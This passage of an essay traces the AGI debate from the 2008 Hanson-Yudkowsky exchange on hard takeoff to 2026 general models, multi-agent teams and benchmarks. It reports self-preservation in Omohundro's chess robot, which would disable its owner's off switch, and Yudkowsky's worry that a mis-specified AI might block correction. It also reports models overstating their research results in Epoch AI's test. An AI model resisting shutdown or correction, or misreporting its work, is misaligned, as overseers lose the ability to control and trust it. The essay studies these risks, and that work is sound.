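A few days later Hanson made the claim more strongly, calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky countered by asking whether a growing baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that babies also inherit much information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct babies' attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with much less built-in information than a baby and to work out the rest as it ran.

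Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that two systems with different architectures would form incompatible concepts of the same apple. He could hardly imagine any two of the designs he had seen at AGI conferences exchanging knowledge. He thought this old problem of integration would let one system pull ahead of the others. Hanson replied that visionaries always chose incompatible designs, whereas commercial developers worked hard to match standards because they gained from sharing.

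### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change could have huge effects was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that general intelligence might resemble "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He called the evidence only a light suggestion, because a few million years is long enough for many changes to accumulate.

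In an earlier post, *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never encountered intelligence. The sceptic argues that if early humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees will be 95 per cent as good at it. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would justify. The dialogue shows how a slight difference in design could exclude a competitor altogether, but as Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments, it proves nothing about how likely this is for AI.

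Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributed the same gap to culture. Humans passed on useful discoveries, and language helped them do so accurately. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, so humans could suddenly pull away without any major change in brain design. Chimpanzees could not copy them, whereas people who came late to farming or industry could still gain a great deal.

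Both explanations fit the facts, so the comparison with chimpanzees could not settle the dispute. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a technical report. His outline in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* includes the question of how much of the gap is due to individual intelligence.

### An AI that improves itself

The other half of Yudkowsky's case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Suppose programmers ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI itself uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

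Yudkowsky compared the effect to compound interest. If *y* is the amount gained, *t* is time and *m* is the rate of return, an investor who spends the interest gains *y* = *mt*. An investor who reinvests it gets growth that depends on the amount already there:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = *e*<sup>*mt*</sup> from a starting amount of 1

One pound invested at 5 per cent a year for 100 years earns £5 if its owner spends the interest, but grows to about £148 if the owner reinvests it continuously. Human engineers had already made computing power grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for that growth to stay merely exponential if the improving computers did the research themselves.

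He expected such a process either to fizzle out or to explode, and compared it to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 2 after 10,000 rounds, but with an average of 1.0006 they grow to about 400,000. An AI's progress could cross a similar threshold when it gained more computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at finding improvements, each improvement would then apply to the whole larger system.

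Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because almost any growth can seem to run away if one picks two things that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of factors affect one another, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

How capable an AI could become by improving itself depends heavily on the returns from each round of improvement. Suppose the first round makes it 10 per cent more capable. If every later round also adds 10 per cent, it will be 117 times as capable after 50 rounds. If each later round adds half the percentage of the one before, its total gain will never exceed about 21 per cent. Nobody in 2008 had measurements that could distinguish these cases, and Yudkowsky said that he could make only qualitative predictions.

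### How large the missing insights were

In his closing post, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or replace. If AI improved mainly through content and developers shared standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but no project could easily pull far ahead of the others. To do so, a team would need a rapid series of architectural discoveries. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2<sup>20</sup>), but Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

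The next day, Yudkowsky described having asked himself much the same question, "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights" and how much was unavoidable detail. After a live debate in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. He set aside the advantages of running on silicon because every competing AI team would have them.

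Yudkowsky thought there were powerful insights left to find. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might reflect some general feature of brain design. People also make systematic errors in reasoning that a better design could avoid. The invention of science had sped up progress in many unrelated fields.

Hanson had other explanations. Scores on different tasks might be correlated because of overall brain chemistry, some errors were a reasonable trade-off for thinking quickly, and science needed a large enough community rather than a new kind of brain. Studies of innovation found that most of its value came from many small advances. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

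Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this for a decade. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes an e-mail exchange in which Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was plainly false. This is a good argument about the insights people had already found, but the missing ones might be different. In 2008 Yudkowsky insisted that whether compact insights existed was a separate question from whether anyone would find them soon.

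In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought that intelligence consisted mainly of many tools, none of them fully general. He said that examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

### Architecture, emulation and universal learning

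Other researchers gave answers that fit neither side. Goertzel, for example, thought the main need was the right architecture for combining different methods. He was then director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, so people disagreed even within that small organisation. Goertzel could point to the human mind, which seems to use several kinds of memory and reasoning together, but the cognitive synergy he hoped for in OpenCog was still unproven.

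In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University considered a way to avoid the question of what general intelligence required: copying a particular human brain closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them under microscopes. Software would trace the cells and connections in the images and build a model, which a computer would run with a simulated body.

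The computing power required depends on how much detail matters. The roadmap gave estimates for several levels, with the year when a million-dollar computer might be fast enough:

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of cells that send electrical pulses | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each cell | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 |
| Chemical activity within each cell as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 |

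Emulating the human brain had the advantage that the brain is known to work. Researchers would have to measure its parts accurately and model how each behaves, but they would not have to discover the principles of intelligence. Even this was difficult. Biologists had published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and more than twenty years later no one could run a faithful copy of it.

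Hanson thought emulation would take two to six decades and would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky agreed that it would work eventually, but compared it to trying to build a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds do it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's expectation look less likely.

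Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had proposed the formula for universal intelligence, looked for one general method of learning. In 2000 Hutter had described an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, much as the formula gives more weight to simpler environments. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all those programs.

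AIXI's definition fits in one equation, which suggests that general intelligence might be simple in principle. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so its simplicity is weak evidence of how complicated a practical system must be. In 2008, approximations of AIXI could handle only very small problems.

There was also some biological evidence for a general learning method. In 2000 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much like those in the visual region. Different parts of the brain may therefore learn in similar ways, though the experiment did not test whether the same method could produce language or planning.

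### What researchers expected

In January 2009, Ng thought human-level intelligence might take over 100 years, which was one of the more cautious forecasts. He told Anthes that nobody would solve the problem within ten years, though he still hoped computers would eventually reach that level.

People at the second AGI conference, in March 2009, were much more optimistic. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 of them. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Asking them to assume huge additional funding changed the dates by only a few years. A strong majority thought that designs integrating several methods were more likely to be critical than any single technique. But the sample was small, and people who attend an AGI conference are likely to think AGI is achievable.

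Legg was even more optimistic, writing in December 2009 that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His estimate and Ng's differed by more than 80 years, although both men worked on machine learning and knew the same results. This suggests that the evidence did not support a precise date.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the main American AI association (the AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Most were sceptical of a sudden "intelligence explosion" and of people losing control of AI systems on a large scale, but they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

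### Why general systems seemed a new kind of risk

Specialised systems could already do harm, for example when a driverless car hit something or a spam filter lost an urgent message. Two 2008 works argued that a general system would be dangerous in a different way, because it could find ways to pursue its goal that its makers had never considered.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at the Memphis conference, Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If it expects to win 1,000 games in the coming year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off today, it can expect 900 wins by doing nothing. If it can disable the switch in the time it would take to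 win five games, it can expect 995, so it would prefer to do that even if it had no fear of death or dislike of its owner.

Deep Blue also tried to win at chess, but it could not have reasoned like the system in Omohundro's example, because its search compared only chess moves and included neither its off switch nor its owner. The danger in the example comes from combining a goal with general knowledge of the world and many possible actions. Omohundro's argument assumes that a system will weigh its long-term prospects and consistently choose the best plan, but designers might be able to build useful general systems that do not.

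Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, warned that programmers could give a system the wrong goal without noticing. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the test photographs but turned out to be distinguishing cloudy days from sunny ones. The army could discard a faulty tank detector, but a general system with a mistaken goal might understand that its makers would want to correct it, and act to prevent them.

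Hanson answered in the debate that developers would have good reasons to be careful. They could test an AI's values, slow its development as it approached human level, and carry insurance against the harm it might do, much as he thought owners of pit bulls should. Yudkowsky replied that testing would not be enough, because an AI that had become far more powerful would be operating under different conditions from those in the tests. Speech recognisers and spam filters had often failed for a similar reason, when their inputs no longer resembled their training data.

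Much of this disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. If AI improved gradually and many groups had similar systems, people could learn from early failures and correct later designs. But if one system could go from weak to dominant within weeks, as Yudkowsky thought possible, its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand. Omohundro's argument did not depend on speed, since even a system that improved slowly might have reason to stop people from switching it off.

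## How general-purpose models were built after 2008

In July 2008, four months before Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, two researchers at NEC's American laboratory presented a small neural network that learned several language tasks at once. Developers of general-purpose models later took this approach much further. They had one network learn translation, chess and question answering from broad data, instead of connecting a separate program for each skill. They joined other components to the network later.

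### Six tasks and one table of words

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) objected that most researchers studied each language task separately and passed one program's output to the next, which spread errors down the chain. Their design covered six tasks. Four of them labelled the words of a sentence by part of speech, by phrase, as names of people or places, and by role in the action (who did what to whom). The fifth was recognising related words, and the sixth was a kind of language modelling.

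The tasks shared only the first layer of the network, a table that gave each of the 30,000 most common words a vector of, for example, 50 numbers. Each task had its own later layers. Training picked a random example from one task, adjusted that task's layers and the shared table to reduce the error, and moved on to the next task. If the phrase examples made the vectors for "smashed" and "ripped" more alike, the role-labelling layers would also start to treat the two words more alike.

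The language model needed no labelled examples. The program took a stretch of 11 words from Wikipedia, made a fake version by replacing the middle word with a random one, and learned to give the real version a higher score *f*. The error for each pair was

max(0, 1 − *f*(real) + *f*(fake))

If the real version scores 2.0 and the fake 1.6, the error is 0.6. Training widens the gap, and the error falls to zero once the real version scores 1 point higher than the fake. The text for this task was 631 million words from Wikipedia, while the labelled data for word roles contained about a million words. In the resulting table, the nearest words to "France" included "Spain" and "Italy", and the nearest to "Xbox" included "PlayStation" and "Dreamcast", although nobody had labelled any of them as countries or games consoles.

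Collobert and Weston cared most about word roles, which they considered the hardest task. With vectors of 50 numbers, the error rates were:

| Tasks learned together with word roles | Error rate on word roles |
|---|---|
| None | 17.33% |
| Names | 17.29% |
| Parts of speech | 16.57% |
| Phrases | 16.39% |
| Related words | 15.17% |
| Language model | 14.30% |
| Language model, parts of speech, phrases and names | 14.44% |

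Collobert and Weston's 2007 network had an error rate of 16.36 per cent, and the leading method based on a full grammatical analysis, which the new network did without, had a rate of 16.54 per cent. Sharing therefore helped, but most of the gain came from the language model, and adding three more tasks to it gave no further improvement. The easier tasks also gained little, with errors on parts of speech falling only from 2.95 to 2.91 per cent. The huge amount of ordinary text used to train the language model seems to have mattered more than the number of tasks.

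Collobert and Weston had trained the language model first, for about a week, and then used its table as the starting point for the other tasks. This was an early form of pretraining, in which a network learns from plentiful general data before it is adapted to a particular task. In *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues developed the method further and deliberately ignored much of what people had built into earlier language programs.

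### Why predicting the next word teaches many skills

Next-word prediction later became the standard pretraining task. The n-gram models of 2008 did this too, but they used only a few preceding words. A transformer can use thousands. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

error = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

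where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is in bits, as in the compression tests that Legg and Hutter discussed.

If the training text contains "7 × 8 = 56", a network that has learned only that a number comes next might give "56" a probability of 1/80, an error of 6.3 bits. One that has learned to multiply might give it 0.9, an error of 0.15 bits. Learning to multiply therefore reduces the error by about 6 bits each time such a calculation occurs. Other skills reduce the error on other passages. Predicting the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story takes some grasp of motives and alibis, and predicting the next move in a record of a chess game is easier for a network that keeps track of the pieces. A network that can translate is better at predicting the English version that follows a French sentence.

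People write about almost everything they do, so a broad collection of text contains traces of a very wide range of tasks. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce a single measure of error across all of them. A network that has learned to work out what "it" refers to in stories can use the same ability in translation or in furniture assembly instructions.

The argument alone could not show which skills a network would acquire. Training rewards a skill only as often as the text calls for it, and a shortcut that predicts equally well earns the same reward. If "7 × 8" is common enough in the text, the network can memorise the answer instead of learning to multiply. Researchers therefore had to train large networks and test them to find out which skills they had acquired.

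### GPT-3 and the prompt

Over the 2010s, researchers shared more and more of the network between tasks. They began by sharing word vectors, as Collobert and Weston had. By 2018 they were pretraining a whole network and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that fine-tuning still required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task, whereas a person often needs only a short instruction.

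OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every word. It learned from 300 billion tokens. After training, these parameters stayed fixed, and a user set the model a task by typing a prompt. After the prompt "dog = chien, house = maison, cheese =", for example, the most probable next word is *fromage*, so predicting the next word produces a translation. This works because the training text is full of glossaries, lists and exercises, and a network can predict their later items better if it picks up the pattern from the earlier ones.

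OpenAI tested the model with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent. The last figure matched the best systems fine-tuned for the task that also had to answer without looking anything up. The smaller models that OpenAI trained for comparison gained less from examples, so the ability to use a prompt seemed to grow with model size.

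GPT-3 was weak at deciding whether one sentence followed from another and at some tests of reading comprehension, and on many tasks it did worse than specialised systems. Brown and colleagues left open whether it learned a new task from the examples in the prompt or only recognised one it had met in training. If it only recognised tasks, it was a very large collection of stored skills, and further from general intelligence than a system that could learn new ones. The researchers tested it on tasks that were unlikely to occur in the training text, such as using an invented word after being given one definition, and it did fairly well.

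Two further kinds of training made the models easier to use and more capable. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on examples of instructions with good answers, and on people's preferences between answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes research showing that models also solved more mathematical problems when they wrote out the intermediate steps, and that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" could be enough to make them do so. From 2024, developers trained models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, rewarding the reasoning that led to correct ones. Models trained this way can improve beyond the examples people have written.

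### Gato: games and robots in the same network

GPT-3 handled only text. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same kind of training to images, video games and robots. Their network, Gato, had about 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights.

Gato could do this because the researchers turned every kind of data into one sequence of tokens. They cut images into small squares, numbered pieces of text from 0 to 31,999, and gave button presses numbers below 1,024. They rounded each joint position or motor force to one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000, so a force in the middle of its range became roughly token 32,512. To play a game, Gato used the recent images and button presses to predict the next press. The console carried out that press and returned a new image, and the process repeated.

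Most of Gato's training data came from specialist agents, each trained by trial and error in one environment. Gato learned to imitate them, so its generality depended on earlier narrow systems. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, did so at 44. At this size, training on a wider range of tasks reduced skill somewhat. The researchers had kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay.

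They also tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of training and then fine-tuning the network on a few demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the other data gave the best results for swinging up a pole and for a simulated assembly task, but pretraining on text and pictures alone made the assembly task harder to learn. For collecting apples in a maze, pretraining on data from similar mazes was enough. For the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looked so different from the pretraining data.

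Gato's most striking success was with a real robot arm. In the pretraining data, the robot always stacked a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the new task. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

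*RoboCat* (2023) describes a later robot controller of the same size that outperformed networks trained for single tasks. It had learned 250 tasks but was only three to six times as large as each of those networks. A much smaller version did worse on the harder tasks, so sharing a network seems to work well only if the network is large enough.

### What developers joined to the network

A model like GPT-3 got its range of abilities from shared training, rather than from the integration that Brachman and Cassimatis had called for. It has no separate modules for translation and arithmetic that people designed and connected. But current systems also have parts that began separately.

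In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues connected an existing image network to an existing language model with a single layer of learned weights. The layer turned the image network's vectors into vectors that the language model could process as if they were words. Specifying a common format had been one of the main obstacles to combining systems in 2008, but here no one had to do it, because training on images with descriptions produced one. Other developers, including Google with its Gemini models, trained one network on text, images and sound together.

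Tools and web search are closer to the older idea of combining specialised systems. A model asked to multiply two long numbers can write a line of code. An ordinary program runs the code and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. Text serves as the shared language that Domingos wanted, so a new tool needs one written description instead of a connection to every other tool. Boss's engineers had to decide in advance when each module would act, but a language model can often tell from a tool's description when to use it.

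Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, warn that such additions can give an illusion of generality. Their term for using a strength to cover up a weakness is "capability contortions". Search can make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts, and a very long prompt can stand in for lasting memory. An assistant that has to reread all the notes on a project before each conversation has not learned the project, and the method becomes expensive and unreliable after days or weeks of work. People use notebooks and search engines too, but a person who consults the same notes every day for a month comes to know most of them.

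### A thousand copies of one model

Developers also join models into teams of agents. An agent here is a model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running programs and editing files. Usually, most agents in a team are copies of one model.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages written for expert readers. Dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They produced 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year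 grant for the same job thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics itself, but a great deal about what formal checking can now do.

The first attempts failed after some early progress, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University group DAPLab helped build. According to DAPLab (2026), the platform's central idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. Each proof was in its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work. A researcher gave occasional instructions about priorities.

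*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November without the special platform or the researcher's guidance. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, each with its own isolated computer. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as much output as the first run. The new proof was a little under two million lines, a seventh as long as the first.

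The second team received the definitions it needed, 47 results from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, so people had already laid out the main stages. Because the team had this help and a newer model, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from its larger size. The run does show that general-purpose tools were enough to coordinate the larger team.

Combining agents made it possible to finish a job that would have been far too long for one, though the early failures show that coordination was a real problem. Each agent was already a general system before it joined. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same underlying model had also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Combining the agents mainly added labour, whereas many researchers in 2008 had hoped that joining narrow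 parts would produce generality.

Some teams of AI agents mix models to save money. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that when Fable 5, a large model, directed workers running on the cheaper Sonnet 5, the team achieved 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance on a web research test at 46 per cent of the cost. Teams without a clear chain of command do less well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with definite inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-term equals with separate goals.

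### Measuring generality by the range of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and adapted the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total:

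| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

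Unlike Nilsson's employment test, this definition requires a single system to have all the abilities. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that rarely occurs in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but because they add the scores, a weak part lowers the total by only a few points. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 a total of zero. The tests are also in English and leave out physical skill. The scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

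### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system has to apply that rule to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires almost no knowledge of the world or of language.

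*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. The second version has rules that combine several steps. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53 per cent on the first version but 3 per cent on the second, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats scores under 5 per cent as noise. The average person scored 60 per cent on the second version. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent.

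The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes these results from the test's organisers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. Astra gained almost 30 points from a change in the software around it, so part of what looks like a model's general ability can depend on how people connect it to a task.

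A high score can also be interpreted in different ways. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) argued that o3's success on the first version did not make it AGI. A system can solve a grid puzzle by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations and checking them against the examples. For most real-world problems, nobody can test solutions so easily beforehand. The objection applies less to the third version, where trying things out uses up actions and lowers the score. But its games still take place in small, tidy worlds with a definite goal, as chess does.

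### Where the models still fall short

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain, and their reports overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. The test covered only one invention, but it suggests that the models were better at carrying out research than at finding a good new idea and judging it honestly.

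Specialised systems have also remained in use in some fields, including hurricane forecasting. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. Up to early September, it had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The model is narrow AI in the 2008 sense because it only forecasts weather. A general-purpose model can fetch the specialised model's forecast and explain it to someone deciding whether to leave home.

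### Whether to call them AGI

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI systems had already reached general intelligence. They said it is unreasonable to demand that a machine be expert in everything or free of mistakes, since no person is, and that a general intelligence does not have to resemble a human one. They also cited Turing's test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the model was instructed to adopt a particular personality, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time.

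Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a system unable to form lasting memories does not match an educated adult, however much it knows. In their view, an AI that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Supporters of the AGI label can reply that a person who loses the ability to form new memories is still generally intelligent. But that person could not learn a new job, and the ability to learn new jobs was a large part of what people in 2008 wanted from AGI.

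The two sides agree on most of the facts. If AGI means performing a very wide range of tasks, including many that no one planned for, there is a strong case for calling the best models of 2026 AGI. The case is weaker if AGI must also keep learning from experience, as an employee does, and weaker still if it must control a body. Epoch AI's test matters less here than it may seem, because very few educated adults could invent a new training method either.

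### Later verdicts on the 2008 debate

In 2023 one reader searched the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky for predictions that events had since tested. The reader concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall, though weighting the topics differently could produce a tie.

Few dispute that Yudkowsky won the argument over brain emulation, which has progressed far less than AI, and over Cyc. Modern systems do not need Cyc's hand-written facts, and by 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

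The reader thought Hanson was right about computing power. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter far more, and guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in computing. One commenter replied by suggesting that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way with their existing hardware if they had been given the later papers on transformers, and that the later hardware would have been less useful without the papers. Another distinguished running a model from training it, since a laptop can run a fairly good language model. Someone replied that such models were much worse than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky had described a mind that could learn.

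They disagreed more sharply about whether AI systems can share what they know. The reader credited Hanson, who had expected designs to converge. Most developers adopted the transformer, improvements to it help many kinds of system, and people routinely reuse one network's learned vectors in another. Several commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train each new model from scratch and two separately trained language models cannot simply pool their knowledge. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine their skills, but generally only if both started from the same partly trained network. The two sides were judging different things, since methods spread easily between developers, as Hanson expected, but the knowledge inside a finished model is much harder to move.

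The evidence on the importance of human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and surpassed every earlier Go program. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design could do without accumulated human skill, but Hanson thought it was weak evidence because Go is a narrow task. Language models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. This fits Hanson's claim that a general system needs an enormous amount of content, but not his dismissal of learning from raw data.

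The central question of 2008 was whether general intelligence would take a few insights or thousands of improvements, and it is still hard to judge who was right. A later reader of the debate leaned towards Hanson, who expected many improvements, and cited a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter objected that the transformer was a simple idea and that the main difference between the two models was the amount of computing. Yudkowsky has said that Hanson's view did not allow for something like GPT-3, a simple design that works across many subjects. The reader found no clear prediction of such a system by Yudkowsky in the debate.

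Both descriptions fit part of the history. Next-word prediction with a transformer is a compact idea that produced a wide range of abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected of insights. But it worked only with vast amounts of human text and computing power, and many teams could copy it. Some commenters thought it too early to judge the debate, because its main subject was what would happen once AI could improve itself without people. Another argued that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, it may never have been a real prediction.
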